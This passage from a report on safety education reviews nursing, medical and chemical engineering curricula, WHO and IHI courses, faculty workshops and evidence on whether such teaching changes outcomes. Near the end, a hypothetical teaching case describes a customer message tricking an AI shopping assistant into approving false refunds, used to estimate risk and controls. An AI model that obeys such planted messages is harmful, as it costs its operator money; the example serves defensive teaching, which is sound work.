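| Evidence-based practice | 41% | 58% |
| Data analysis for quality improvement | 16% | 29% |
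| Using error-reporting systems | 17% | 18% |
| Root cause analysis of errors | 17% | 15% |

Only four of the items they compared improved significantly, and with more than 30 comparisons, one or two would be expected to do so by chance. They call this modest progress, but it is little evidence of the project's effect, since the second group graduated around the time the pilot schools were starting. The survey better describes nursing education just before the reform. Seven in ten nurses felt very prepared in safety, but fewer than one in five felt very prepared to report an error through the hospital's system, so the graduates' answers, like their schools', depended on how the question was worded.

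*National Study of Quality, Safety, and Just Culture in Prelicensure Nursing Education* (Altmiller, 2024) reports answers from 268 students in 46 states, collected in 2021, after the reform. Students in their final semester were more confident than beginners that they had the skills to deliver safe care (6.05 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale). But they were less comfortable reporting safety events that involved other people (4.96 against 5.51) and less likely to think that their program treated such events as a chance to improve.

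Altmiller takes the rising confidence as a sign that faculty are teaching the competencies. But confidence could equally rise in anyone who spends two or more years learning a job, and the survey had no comparison group of students who weren't taught the competencies. It also compared different students at each stage instead of following the same ones. About 52,000 students were invited, and roughly one in 200 ended up in the results. The fall in trust is a little more convincing, since three smaller studies had found the same pattern.

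Little of the evidence comes from anyone other than the nurse being assessed. *Preceptor and self-evaluation competencies among new RN graduates*, by Prion, Berman and colleagues, describes a 35-item form on which experienced nurses rate what a new graduate does. The study tested whether the form gave consistent ratings, not whether graduates had learned more at schools that used the competencies. In *The impact of The Quality and Safety Education (QSEN) program*, junior nurses who took a course based on the competencies scored higher afterward on all the scales. But they were already working as nurses, and scores taken soon after a course don't show what they did on the ward months later.

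### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint is that nursing programs are already full. A presentation in ANA's *QSEN Quality Competencies* (2016), from an American Nurses Association conference, counts 162 statements of knowledge, skills and attitudes, too many for each to have its own lecture. Cronenwett and colleagues wrote that no single course or online module could develop the competencies, and wanted teachers to work them into existing classes, simulations and ward placements. This answers the complaint about time, but it makes the reform depend on every clinical instructor, many of whom had no training in it, and makes it easy for schools to relabel what they were already doing.

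Dolansky and Moore, who helped run the project, made a similar criticism in 2013. Many teachers told them that they had integrated the competencies, but closer inspection showed that they were still teaching students to care for individual patients, with little about the hospital as a whole. Dolansky and Moore proposed teaching students how the parts of a hospital affect one another. They cite an experiment with 102 health professions students in which the group that got the most such teaching scored higher afterward on a systems-thinking questionnaire than groups that got little or none. The students rated their own thinking, so this result has the same weakness as the other surveys.

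Another criticism is that what new nurses learn at school differs from what they meet on the ward. Some hospitals have responded by adopting the competencies. The hospital of the University of Alabama at Birmingham mapped its orientation for new nurses onto the competencies and tested the nurses before and afterward. One experienced nurse with an associate degree said that some of the questions "require doctorate", which suggests how unfamiliar the material was.

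Nursing schools may lag behind hospitals in how they treat mistakes. Altmiller notes that hospitals have spent years encouraging staff to report errors without fear of punishment, while nursing students who make an error can face a warning or dismissal. In a 2017 study by Joanne Disch and colleagues, half of the schools that replied had no policy on student errors. A student who is taught that errors come from systems, and then sees a classmate dismissed over one, will probably remember the dismissal better than the lesson. Hospitals have not solved this either, and their staff still tend to rate them poorly on how they respond to errors. But a school can at least set up a way to report errors. On a scale from 27 to 189, students in Altmiller's survey rated their program's fairness and openness at 153 on average if it had a reporting system and 119 if it did not, though schools that set up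 such a system may have been fairer to begin with.

### After the grants

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave about $5.9 million for the first three phases, according to QSEN's *Project Overview*, and another $964,388 in 2012 to extend the work to graduate programs. That is roughly $6.9 million over less than ten years, a small sum for an attempt to change a whole profession's education.

In 2012 the project moved from the University of North Carolina to Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, which took over the website and the annual conference. The title of a 2017 article in a journal supplement on the project raised the question of whether the reform was sustainable. Volunteers kept part of the project going. In 2024, Gerry Altmiller of The College of New Jersey described a task force of 110 faculty members who shared ideas and did research together.

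The competencies now matter mostly through the *Essentials*. AACN rewrote that document in 2021 around ten domains, including quality and safety, person-centered care, work with other professions, and information technology, so most of the original six competencies are still recognizable. In the new edition, AACN also calls on nursing schools to treat errors fairly. Dolansky, Dick and colleagues (2024) trace the older competencies through the new document in *The QSEN Competency Legacy Threaded Through the Entry-Level AACN Essentials*.

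The project's website was still up in August 2026, but it is unclear who pays for it. In 2013 Dolansky and Moore asked for a review of the competencies and suggested that some might need updating. In September 2025 QSEN was still showing the 2007 competencies for new nurses.

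## Free curricula from the World Health Organization and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American nonprofit known for helping hospitals reduce infections, published free patient safety curricula. WHO wrote its curriculum for schools, while IHI offered its own directly to students. The nursing project's material was also free, but it probably reached most schools through standards that accreditors enforced. No such standards supported the WHO and IHI curricula.

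### WHO's guide and a lesson from it

WHO published a patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools in 2009. In 2011 it published the *Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide*, which also covers dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. More than 50 experts contributed. Part A introduces patient safety to teachers and helps them plan a course. Part B contains 11 ready-to-teach topics, and a school can teach all of them or only one.

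Infection control is one of the topics. WHO's advice on hand hygiene names five moments when a health worker should clean her hands: before touching a patient, before a clean procedure, after contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the things around a patient. In class, a teacher might describe a nurse who cleans her hands at the door, pulls back the curtain around a bed and then connects a drip to the patient's vein. Students should notice that she needed to clean her hands again after touching the curtain, because connecting the drip could put bacteria into the patient's blood. The teacher can then ask why a careful nurse would skip this. If the only gel dispenser is at the door and she has 12 patients, a dispenser at each bed will probably help more than a reminder.

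A public university in Jordan taught this topic and the introductory one to 373 nursing students in the 2019–20 academic year, according to *The patient safety curriculum*. The instructors left out the other nine topics because money was short. They kept WHO's lectures but used recent Jordanian incidents as the cases, and explained how staff had dealt with each.

### The field test

WHO began testing its patient safety curriculum guide in September 2011 at 12 schools, two in each of its six regions, including universities in Ethiopia, India, Mexico and Scotland. Two other schools withdrew because of scheduling problems. Each school agreed to teach at least four topics and could use its own teaching methods. *Field Test of the World Health Organization Multi-Professional Patient Safety Curriculum Guide* (Farley, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) reports surveys of 1,410 students before the teaching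 and 1,036 after it. The surveys tested students only on the topics their school taught.

| Topic | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| What patient safety is | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Human factors (how people interact with equipment and surroundings) | 1.5% | 9.2% |
| Systems and complexity | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Teamwork | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Learning from errors | 12.1% | 7.1% |
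| Managing clinical risk | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Quality improvement methods | No school taught it | No school taught it |
| Engaging patients | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Infection control | 11.9% | 46.9% |
| Invasive procedures | 15.6% | 38.1% |
| Medication safety | 7.7% | 14.1% |
| All topics | 10.7% | 20.8% |

The share of correct answers doubled, as Farley and colleagues emphasize, but students still got about four in five questions wrong after the course. The schools complained that the questions were very hard, which may explain the low scores. The share of students who rated their own knowledge of patient safety highly rose from 19 to 56 percent, so many seem to have overestimated what they had learned.

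The biggest gains were on infection control and invasive procedures, where there are definite rules to learn. The gain on systems also looks large, but only 19 students took that part of the second survey. Scores on learning from errors, which is close to the central idea of the subject, went down. Different numbers of students answered this part before and after, so the fall could simply reflect who answered. Students' views on whether it is easier to find someone to blame after an error hardly changed.

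WHO evaluated its own guide, writing the questions and collecting the answers itself. The schools had volunteered, and the study did not survey students at similar schools that had added no new teaching. Only about a fifth of the students had taken a patient safety course before, so almost any teaching might have raised their scores. The study also did not examine how students later cared for patients.

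The teachers' experiences are probably more useful than the scores to a school considering the guide. The teachers liked the slides and case studies best. All the schools found the material suitable for their countries, although several changed the cases to local ones. Dental schools had the most trouble because WHO had written mainly about hospitals. Some teachers worried about their workload. Fitting the topics into existing courses helped, but made patient safety less visible. One school said it skipped quality improvement because none of its faculty knew enough about it, a gap the nursing project also kept finding in the United States.

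### Endorsing it, translating it and teaching it

In 2022 and 2023, WHO surveyed its member states about their progress on patient safety. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* reports that 108 replied, each through one designated official. According to WHO's *Global patient safety report 2024*, 17 percent of them had adopted or adapted the guide nationally, 45 percent said that adoption was under way, and about a quarter had done nothing. The 17 percent is about 18 countries. If none of the countries that didn't reply had adopted the guide, that would be about 9 percent of WHO's 194 member states.

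Even these 18 countries may not have taught it. A health ministry can endorse a guide with a letter, and one official can't easily know what happens in every nursing school in the country. "Under way" could mean as little as one committee meeting. The survey came more than a decade after the 2011 edition, so in some of those countries the work has presumably been under way for a long time.

The 2024 report gives some clearer examples. Iran has translated the guide but has not yet built it into its degree courses. Mongolia has translated it and began a six-month training course in 2022. Malaysia's patient safety course for junior health professionals, which began in 2017, follows the guide. In Singapore and Switzerland, the guide has gained some of the force it lacked when WHO published it. Singapore based its national list of outcomes for medical graduates on it, and Switzerland put parts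 of it into the competencies that medical schools must teach, though the teaching still varies from school to school.

WHO's *Mustercurriculum Patientensicherheit* (2018) is the German translation of its patient safety curriculum, which the Charité university hospital in Berlin produced with partners in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In the foreword, the translators say they hope people will use it intensively. A translation lets professors who can't easily work in English teach the subject, but it doesn't give them a reason to do so.

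Countries can also teach patient safety without the guide. A fifth of those that replied said they included it in the undergraduate curriculum of every health profession, and another 53 percent in at least one. Nursing was furthest ahead, and 67 percent of countries reported some patient safety in nurses' education. Of the countries that had fully included it at both undergraduate and postgraduate level, 65 percent had adopted the guide. The guide may have helped them do so, as WHO suggests, but a government that cares about patient safety is likely both to adopt the guide and to include the subject in curricula. Only 14 percent of countries made patient safety competencies part of licensing, so in most places a school could ignore the guide without penalty.

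Saudi Arabia has a national patient safety center and hosted a summit of health ministers on patient safety in 2019, but its universities have taught the subject unevenly. In May 2024, WHO sent a mission to Riyadh to help universities use the guide. WHO (2024) reports that academics there described the existing teaching as "scattered" and delivered in "bits and pieces". Students said they had come across the concept only after graduating. Nursing programs did better and introduced the basics early.

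The mission's report is only a rough guide to what Saudi students learn, because the mission gathered opinions in small groups over four days and the published text still has an "X" in place of some participant numbers. But academics at the meeting were still discussing how to fit the topics into their courses 13 years after WHO had offered free lectures on them to every school in the world.

There seems to be no later count of adoption. WHO planned to repeat its survey every two years, but its *Progress reports* (April 2025) still relied on the data from May 2023. By then WHO was revising the guide and developing a course on the essentials of patient safety for the WHO Academy, its training arm.

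### The Open School

IHI launched its Open School in September 2008. Its director, Jill Duncan, said in *IHI program building foundation for more quality-conscious providers* that many schools taught little or nothing about improvement and safety, "so we wanted to bring it directly to students." Medical, nursing and other health students could take short, free online courses and earn a certificate for completing a set. Students also ran local chapters, which organized campus events.

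One of the introductory courses teaches the Model for Improvement, a method for testing a change on a small scale before spreading it. Suppose a nursing student at a clinic notices that patients with high blood pressure often leave without a second reading. She checks 20 records and finds a second reading in only nine. She then ties a reminder card to one nurse's blood pressure cuff for an afternoon, and four of that nurse's five patients get a second reading. Five patients are too few to prove much, so she tries the card with three nurses for a week. On busy days the nurses still skip the second reading because another patient needs the chair. The student has learned that a second chair would help the clinic more than the cards. The Open School also offered a practicum in which students could do a small project like this with a faculty member's support.

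By May 2009, 12,000 students had registered and 122 schools in 12 countries had chapters, according to O'Reilly (2009). About 4,000 medical students were taking courses. American medical schools had roughly 75,000 students at the time, so at most about one in 20 was taking courses, even if all 4,000 were American. That was a good start for a program less than a year old. Registrations later passed 22,000.

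IHI now reports more than 9 million course completions, a total that counts a person once for each course and presumably includes hospital staff whose employers pay for access. An undated count from when the certificate took 16 courses is a better measure of persistence. About 238,000 students and residents had finished at least one course, and about 47,000 of them, or one in five, had finished all 16. That rate is higher than in most free online courses, where often fewer than one in ten of the people who enroll finish, partly because it leaves out everyone who enrolled and finished nothing. Some of those who finished were also required to.

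### When schools made the courses compulsory

Residency programs began to require the courses. *Science of quality improvement* describes a teaching hospital system in Qatar where residents must understand quality improvement to progress through their training. As one check, the program requires them to complete six Open School courses within two years of starting, and it gives them free access. Each resident also joins an improvement project, in a group of about five.

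*Using QI Methodology to Improve a Program's QI Curriculum* describes a residency that goes further. In their first year, residents take the IHI courses, attend seven to ten 50-minute workshops, and try to improve one of their own habits. In the next two years they plan and lead group projects with other professions. Each resident also investigates a safety event involving a patient whom residents had treated, and presents the findings at a conference. The free courses replace a few introductory lectures, but the rest of the program requires faculty time and a hospital willing to let residents investigate its mistakes.

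There is little evidence on what students learn from the Open School courses alone, because schools usually combine online courses with other teaching. *Effectiveness of a quality improvement curriculum for medical students* (Tartaglia and Walker, 2015) compared 22 Ohio State University students who took an honors elective with 12 who had only the standard teaching. The elective combined online modules, which were not necessarily IHI's, with discussions, readings, reflective writing and a supervised project. Because students chose the elective and it mixed several kinds of teaching, even a large advantage for them would not show whether the modules had contributed anything.

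The certificate was also a weak test of skill. A student could earn it at home without ever telling a colleague about a mistake. Some promoters told students it would look good on a residency application, much as Louvar had said recruiters valued SAChE's certificates in chemical engineering. Some students who believed this probably clicked through the courses just to get the certificate.

### The end of free student accounts

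For years the Open School had a free version and a paid one. Students and residents got the 13 courses that by then made up the basic certificate, and paying users got the full catalog and continuing education credits. On 1 May 2025 IHI stopped offering free student accounts. Universities and residency programs now have to buy a group subscription to give their students those 13 courses. Individuals can pay for their own access, and IHI offers three free sample courses, including the introduction to patient safety.

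IHI gave no reason in its notice, but keeping courses up to date and answering users' questions costs money. SAChE can keep its student courses free partly because chemical companies support it. IHI has hospitals as paying customers, but it evidently decided that universities should pay too.

Charging for the Open School defeats much of its original purpose, since IHI created it for students whose schools taught them little about safety. Those schools are less likely to buy a subscription, so their students are now the most likely to have to pay themselves. Students at a school with an enthusiastic faculty member will probably notice little difference, because the school will pay.

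### What local leaders had to add

WHO's guide is of little use until a teacher decides to teach from it, whereas a student could use the Open School without anyone's permission. The Open School could therefore reach students in schools that had no interest in safety, and in its first year it did so faster than any accreditor could have changed a rule. But the students who signed up had to care about safety already, because a student who thinks that only careless doctors make mistakes has little reason to take a course about system failures.

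WHO's guide could reach that student, because a school can put its topics on the timetable for everyone, but someone at the school has to want to do so. All 12 schools in the field test had a person responsible for using the guide, so their results are probably better than a school would get if a dean simply downloaded it. In Saudi Arabia, participants named poor leadership as one of the reasons safety teaching had not developed. The programs in Qatar and the United States had someone with the power to require residents to finish the courses, and the program in Qatar also had a deadline.

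Both organizations had the most trouble reaching places with the fewest resources. WHO scored regions out of 10 on patient safety in professional education, giving Europe 6.0, the Western Pacific 6.1 and Africa 2.9. Yet WHO estimates that unsafe care contributes to 2.6 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. A free guide saves the cost of writing a curriculum, but teaching it costs much more. The university in Jordan got all 11 topics free but had the resources to teach only two.

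Language can also be a barrier. Most teachers in WHO's field test found the guide's English easy to understand, but there was a request for a Spanish version, and Farley and colleagues expected English to limit the guide's use in some countries. IHI offers 13 of its 39 courses in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. It works on the Arabic version with Qatar's Hamad Medical Corporation, which adapted the material to the region, but organizations now pay for that version too.

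Machine learning has free safety courses of its own, but there seem to be no published figures on how many people finish them or what they learn. The ML Safety Course, which Dan Hendrycks created at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, covers ways to make models robust, monitor them and align them with human values, along with accident models from engineering. An oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* after watching the videos and browsing the review questions. The engineer liked the systematic approach to risk but complained that the course introduces STAMP, the accident model behind the method that Hong and colleagues used on the hiking chatbot, and never applies it.

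## Preparing teachers who lack safety experience

Free lectures and accreditation rules achieve little in a department where nobody knows the subject well enough to teach it. Engineers learn process safety mostly in plants, but many chemical engineering professors have only worked in research. Clinicians learn patient safety mostly in hospitals, and many senior doctors finished training before medical schools taught it.

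### Who teaches process safety

When AIChE surveyed readers of its magazine, only 32 percent thought their undergraduate instructors had been competent to teach process safety. Many of those readers graduated decades ago, but professors still make similar complaints about their own departments. In the 2023 survey by Ford and colleagues, six respondents described trouble staffing a required process safety course. One wrote that "most faculty are not eager to teach such a course". About 20 other comments concerned the subject's industrial side, and several mentioned colleagues with little or no industry experience.

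Daniel Crowl, the textbook author, helped write up the survey. His personal impression was that the comments about staffing had not changed since 1990, although professors now have far more material and training available.

Ford and colleagues also tried to check whether the complaints were fair. They had not asked respondents about their careers, so they looked at the LinkedIn profiles and faculty web pages of the 48 who called themselves process safety instructors, and found work histories for all but two. They concluded that the concern about industrial experience was justified. An earlier survey had covered instructors of capstone design courses, who were more likely to have worked in industry.

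Instructors in departments that only spread process safety across other courses were more likely to have industrial experience than those in departments with a required course. But only 12 of the 44 departments that spread the material had a respondent who identified as a process safety instructor, and those 12 were probably the people who cared most about the subject. The comparison left out their colleagues, such as a thermodynamics professor who adds one problem about a leaking tank. Among instructors who had worked in industry, those in departments with a required course had usually stayed there longer than those in departments without one.

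It is less clear how much industrial experience improves the teaching. One respondent said some students don't connect with the subject unless the instructor can describe first-hand experiences. Another doubted that any university course could do a credible job, because most of process safety concerns running a plant, which students learn from the people who run one. This is a fair point about procedures such as handing over a pump for maintenance, but it applies much less to sizing a relief valve, which a professor can teach from a book.

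### Four days at a plant

Crowl and two other professors, Ronald Willey and Chip Howat, began running faculty workshops at company sites as early as 1989, according to *Closing the Gap Between Industry Needs and Academic Training* (Flodman, 2023). AIChE greatly expanded the workshops as part of the overhaul of SAChE. It reports that nearly 100 faculty members from 81 universities signed up for four-day workshops at Archer Daniels Midland, Cargill, Chevron and Dow in the summer of 2016. Eighty-one is about half the number of chemical engineering programs in the US, though some participants may have come from abroad.

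At each site, the company's engineers showed the professors around and explained process safety questions from their work. Professors paid only for travel, and housing and meals were free, according to AIChE's *Free CCPS Faculty Process Safety Workshops* (2018). The same terms applied to AIChE's *2024 BASF Sponsored CCPS Faculty Workshop*. Attendance had passed 800 by 2023.

The early workshops had a weakness that Flodman, who attended three of them and later helped run the program, describes frankly. The host company mostly decided the technical content, and some presenters passed on information without showing professors how to use it in a course. When the pandemic moved the workshops online in 2020, the organizers rebuilt them around six questions from Crowl and Louvar's textbook, which in plain terms are:

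1. Which materials and conditions in the process are dangerous?
2. What could turn them into an accident?
3. How much harm would that accident do?
4. How frequent would it be?
5. How large is the risk, taking harm and frequency together?
6. What equipment and procedures keep the risk down?

The host now takes one process, invents an accident scenario and answers each question in turn. Professors then practice fitting one question into a course they already teach. In fluid mechanics, for example, students can calculate how much liquid escapes from a leaking pipe, which helps answer the third question. Flodman points out that a professor can do this without the department's permission. The organizers kept this format when in-person workshops resumed.

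In 2021, 145 professors who had attended the workshop between 2016 and 2020 answered a survey about what they had done since. Eighty-seven percent said the workshop had prompted them to add process safety to a course, and 91 percent said they had used workshop content in one. The second figure is presumably higher because some already taught the subject. The answers were self-reported, and enthusiasts were more likely to reply. But even if nobody else used the content, the 91 percent would be about 130 of the roughly 700 people AIChE had trained by early 2022, or nearly one in five.

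After a Chevron workshop in 2014, Flodman started adding process safety to laboratory and process control courses at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln. Two years later, Flodman and the department chair attended the workshop at Cargill, and the department then created a required process safety course. Organizers would do well to invite chairs along with junior professors, because chairs can change degree requirements, which junior professors usually can't.

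The companies' role in the workshops risks bias, as with other industry-supplied material. In 2016 Chevron held its workshop in Richmond, California, where its refinery had caught fire four years earlier. A company that has recently had an accident has a lot to teach, but also good reason to be careful about what it shows. Participants quoted in AIChE's *Faculty Summer Vacations Focused on Safety* praised BASF for being "open & honest", but AIChE published the piece to promote the campaign that pays for the workshops.

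### Teaching doctors to teach safety

Medical schools have plenty of teachers with hospital experience, but many of them lack training in the methods of patient safety, such as tracing an error back to its causes or measuring whether a change helped. *Teaching for Quality*, a report by Headrick, Baron and colleagues for the Association of American Medical Colleges, set a target for every medical school and teaching hospital to have a "critical mass" of able teachers by 2022. All clinical faculty would be proficient in patient safety, some would be expert teachers of it, and a few would do research on it.

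In 2012 the AAMC created a course to help, also called Teaching for Quality (Te4Q). The original version trained up to 30 faculty members at one institution over 15 to 18 months. It began with a workshop that lasted a day and a half. Each participant found a gap in the institution's safety teaching, designed and carried out a project to fill it, and presented the results. *Information Session* (Nash and Skoufalos, 2014) gives the agenda for a workshop at Thomas Jefferson University, which covered how adults learn, how to assess students, how to evaluate a program with Kirkpatrick's model and how to win over colleagues.

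Applicants to that workshop needed some formal training in quality improvement or patient safety, and experience using it. The course therefore prepared people who knew the subject to teach it, but did little for a hospital where nobody knew it. The AAMC has since relaunched it as a virtual course. According to AAMC's *Teaching for Quality (Te4Q)*, participants must design and present a teaching activity, among other requirements, to earn the certificate.

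Some institutions adapted the course to reach more people. In Michigan, a group of community hospitals encouraged participants to take two of IHI's online modules first and gave each project a coach. *Delivering the AAMC "Teaching for Quality" Program through a Community-Based GME Collaborative* (Church, Corser et al., 2018) reports that 34 people enrolled in two rounds and produced 26 projects. Only about half were about teaching quality and safety. Most of the others dealt directly with patient care issues, such as waiting times for surgery. Those projects may have been useful, but they didn't train anyone to teach.

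At the University of California, San Francisco, teams rather than individuals did the projects. *Jump-Starting Faculty Development in Quality Improvement and Patient Safety Education* (van Schaik, Chang and colleagues, 2019) reports that 35 faculty members attended a workshop there in January 2015 and that all five projects were running by the fall of 2016. The projects included online modules for faculty new to the subject and a local certificate in teaching it. This is better evidence than a feedback form because it shows that the faculty built something, though it doesn't show how many colleagues used it.

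*Development of a Train-the-Trainer Quality Improvement Curriculum* (Sonstein and Hommel, 2024) describes a much shorter course, a two-hour workshop at the University of Texas Medical Branch where small groups critiqued the kind of flawed project plan a student might submit. The typical participant scored 36 percent on a knowledge test beforehand, 77 percent a month later and 57 percent after six months, losing about half of the gain. Nine of the 23 participants answered the six-month survey. Four of them had started or supported an improvement project, four had mentored students on one, and three had changed a course. Sonstein and Hommel note that the people who replied were probably the most enthusiastic.

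These courses have not ended the shortage. Sonstein and Hommel, citing a 2012 review by Brian Wong and colleagues, write that many institutions struggle to find faculty with enough expertise. *Maximizing impact of faculty development through purposeful design* lists the small number of trained educators as one reason for slow progress in teaching the subject. In October 2021, just before the AAMC report's target year, Choi, Moriates and colleagues wrote in *CLER Pursuing Excellence* that many teaching hospitals still had too few faculty with the right training, skills and attitudes.

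Choi and colleagues describe eight institutions that joined a four-year ACGME project to improve how residents learn in hospitals. Faculty training was one of four areas they could start with, and none chose it. When they turned to it later, nearly all were short of time and money. The San Francisco institution gave doctors credit toward their clinical targets for coaching improvement work, so that teaching didn't put them behind. This credit probably matters more than the content of any workshop, since a doctor who loses income by teaching safety is unlikely to do it for long.

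### Other ways to fill the gap

A department without an expert can also invite a guest, share a course with a practitioner or use ready-made modules.

| Approach | Cost to the department | Reach | Dependence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own teachers | Days or months of faculty time | Every later class that the teacher takes | Mostly during the training |
| Guest lecturer | An hour of class and some organizing | One class per visit | Lasts as long as the visits do |
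| Joint teaching with an engineer or clinician | A practitioner's time every week | One course | High, and the course may end if the partner leaves |
| Ready-made modules | Little or nothing, unless the provider charges | Anyone with a computer | High for content, though nobody needs to visit |

Training teachers reaches the most students if the teachers go on to teach the material. A professor who adds process safety to a required course with 60 students a year will teach it to 600 students in ten years. AIChE also runs two-day bootcamps in which industrial instructors teach students directly. Between 2016 and early 2022, 32 bootcamps reached a little over 1,000 students, while US departments awarded more than 8,000 chemical engineering degrees a year.

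When experts train teachers who then train others, something can be lost at each step. *SDM:HOSP* reports on a hospital program that taught 84 clinicians to train their colleagues in making decisions together with patients. These clinicians trained 547 others in the first year, but nobody systematically evaluated that second round of teaching.

Guest lecturers cost little and bring real stories, and respondents to the 2023 survey valued them. But guests rarely set the exam. One respondent also said that anything to do with design or safety in the department depended on industry professionals, so the department would lose the subject if they stopped coming.

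Some courses combine several of these approaches. *Near-peers improve patient safety training in the preclinical curriculum* (Raty, Teal and colleagues, 2017) describes a course for medical students that used seven IHI modules, lectures and small-group discussions, with residents among the teachers. Choi and colleagues report that faculty at Our Lady of the Lake, a hospital in Louisiana, received a short weekly lesson by email with enough material for a 15-minute conversation on the ward. This requires much less work from a busy doctor than earning a certificate, and residents see someone they work for take the subject seriously.

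### Who could prepare machine learning faculty?

Machine learning departments are short of teachers even before they add safety. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of large computing departments. Of the 56 that replied, 95 percent named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to offering more courses in AI, machine learning and robotics. The survey did not cover safety, but a department that can't staff its introductory course will be reluctant to move a qualified teacher to a safety course. In discussions with 202 people involved in AI education, Cowit and colleagues also heard that faculty have little time to retrain.

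Unlike a chemical engineering professor, who can't run a refinery on campus, a machine learning professor can download an open model and spend an afternoon trying to make it misbehave. But it's much harder to learn at a university how a company monitors a system with millions of users, what its staff do when the system starts failing, or who can delay a release. For the most advanced systems, a few companies hold most of that knowledge.

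Those companies could host workshops like AIChE's, and the six questions would carry over fairly well. Suppose the host presents a fictional shopping assistant that can refund customers. The hazard is that the assistant can pay out money, and a customer's message could trick it into approving a false claim. If it can refund up to $200 per conversation without approval and handles 1,000 conversations a day, the company could lose up to $200,000 a day. Testers can estimate how often the trick works, and a lower limit or a human check would reduce the loss. A professor could use this example in class the following week.

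AI companies might be less willing hosts, though. A chemical company can show visitors a relief valve without revealing how it makes its product, but an AI company may regard its safety methods and failures as trade secrets. There are also far fewer possible hosts, since CCPS has nearly 300 member companies and only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Professors may depend on those same companies for research funding and computing power, which could bias the workshops. A professional society could reduce this risk by setting the questions and sending an independent professor to each workshop, as AIChE does.

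Organizations that use machine learning, such as hospitals and banks, could also host teachers. They know less about how developers build models, but they see what happens when staff rely on the models, and many graduates will work at such organizations. Government and nonprofit groups that test models could teach how to find failures. Doctoral students returning from company internships could help teach a course, much as residents do in medicine, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

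Workshops in machine learning would also go out of date faster. Crowl and Louvar's textbook has lasted more than three decades through four editions, but a session on the weaknesses of one model might be outdated within a year. Organizers would do better to spend most of each workshop on questions that apply to any system.

The organizers should also find out whether the workshop works. If more professors apply than there are places, they could choose by lottery and, a year later, compare the syllabi and exams of the professors who got in with those of the professors who didn't. This would cost little, and they would learn more from it than from asking the people who attended.

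## Whether safety teaching changes behavior and outcomes

Most evaluations of safety teaching rely on asking attendees. Medicine has far more of these evaluations than chemical engineering, and researchers have reviewed them several times since 2007. Trainees usually know more after a safety course. There is some evidence that they also behave differently, but very little that fewer patients are harmed.

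### The reviews since 2007

Romsai Boonyasai and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published the first large review of quality improvement teaching in 2007, covering 39 studies from 1980 to April 2007. Nine of the ten studies that tested clinicians' knowledge reported only gains. Twenty-eight studies measured clinical results, such as whether patients got the right tests, and eight reported only improvements. In Quality Digest's *QI Projects May Not Improve Patient Safety and Outcomes* (2007), Boonyasai says that doctors learn to find and fix problems in patients, but the skill doesn't necessarily carry over to problems in hospitals.

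*Teaching Quality Improvement and Patient Safety to Trainees* (Wong, Etchells and colleagues, 2010) covers only medical students and residents. It identifies 41 curricula published between 2000 and January 2009, 27 of which had been evaluated. Trainees changed something about local care in 13 of the studies, and a care process improved significantly in seven.

Kirkman, Sevdalis and colleagues (2015), in *The outcomes of recent patient safety education interventions for trainee physicians*, continued the search to May 2014 but included only courses on the core ideas of patient safety. None of the 26 studies they found showed a benefit to patients. Starr, Kautz and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Improvement Education for Health Professionals*, searched through 2013 and included all the health professions. Of the 99 studies they found, 11 percent assigned people at random and 53 percent included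 a clinically relevant measure.

Later reviews cover literature up to 2018. One found 29 studies of improvement teaching for medical students, about eight of which reported benefits to patients. Another drew on 218 records about students and residents. Thirty-five of these described better patient care, but only 15 gave figures.

| Review | Search period | Number included | Clinical results |
|---|---|---|---|
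| Boonyasai and colleagues | 1980 to April 2007 | 39 | 28 measured them; 8 reported only improvements |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000 to January 2009 | 41 | 7 significantly improved a care process |
| Kirkman and colleagues | January 2009 to May 2014 | 26 | None measured benefit to patients |
| Starr and colleagues | Up to December 2013 | 99 | 53% included a clinical measure |
| Improvement teaching for medical students | 2009 to 2018 | 29 | About 8 reported benefit to patients |
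| Improvement teaching for students and residents | Up to August 2018 | 218 | 35 described better patient care, 15 with figures |

Much of the difference between these results comes from what the reviewers counted. Kirkman and colleagues counted safety courses, while most of the others counted quality improvement teaching, which often includes a project. If residents try to get more diabetic patients' feet examined, someone will count the exams before and after, so the study has a clinical measure. Starr and colleagues found that the odds of reporting a clinical measure were about 14 times higher for studies with a project. This finding is about how often researchers measured patient care, not how often it improved. Even a successful project shows only that a supervised group fixed one problem, and its members may never try to fix anything in their next job.

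The reviews probably also miss failures. Another review covered 39 studies, published up to March 2013, in which trainees took part in improvement work on real patient care. Twenty-eight reported clinical improvements and none reported that anything had got worse. Attempts to change a hospital sometimes make things worse, so some unsuccessful attempts were presumably never published.

### What trainees know and what they do

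Kirkman and colleagues sorted the 26 studies in their review with a version of the Kirkpatrick levels that splits learning into attitudes and knowledge, and results into changes to the organization and benefits to patients. Most studies measured outcomes at several levels.

| Level | Studies that measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | 19 | 92% of students rated a three-day course excellent or very good |
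| 2a. Attitudes | 20 | Students improved on 9 of 10 questions about safety |
| 2b. Knowledge and skills | 14 | Test scores rose from 29% to 74%, then fell to 49% within a year |
| 3. Behavior | 16 | Residents who had filed no event reports for two years began filing 28 a quarter |
| 4a. Organization | 6 | Residents proposed 46 changes, 8 of which became permanent |
| 4b. Patients | 0 | None |

The evidence on knowledge is the strongest, because 12 of the 14 studies used objective tests instead of asking people how much they had learned. However, the Health Foundation's *Quality improvement training for healthcare professionals* (2012), a wider survey of the research by a British charity, reports that evaluations mostly measured how much people thought they knew.

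Teachers don't have to be experts to produce some gains. *Changing medical student attitudes to patient safety* describes a study at four Australian medical schools where the tutors had no earlier training in patient safety. A year after the teaching ended, students still had better attitudes on four of the nine main questions, including the value of teamwork and the danger of long working hours.

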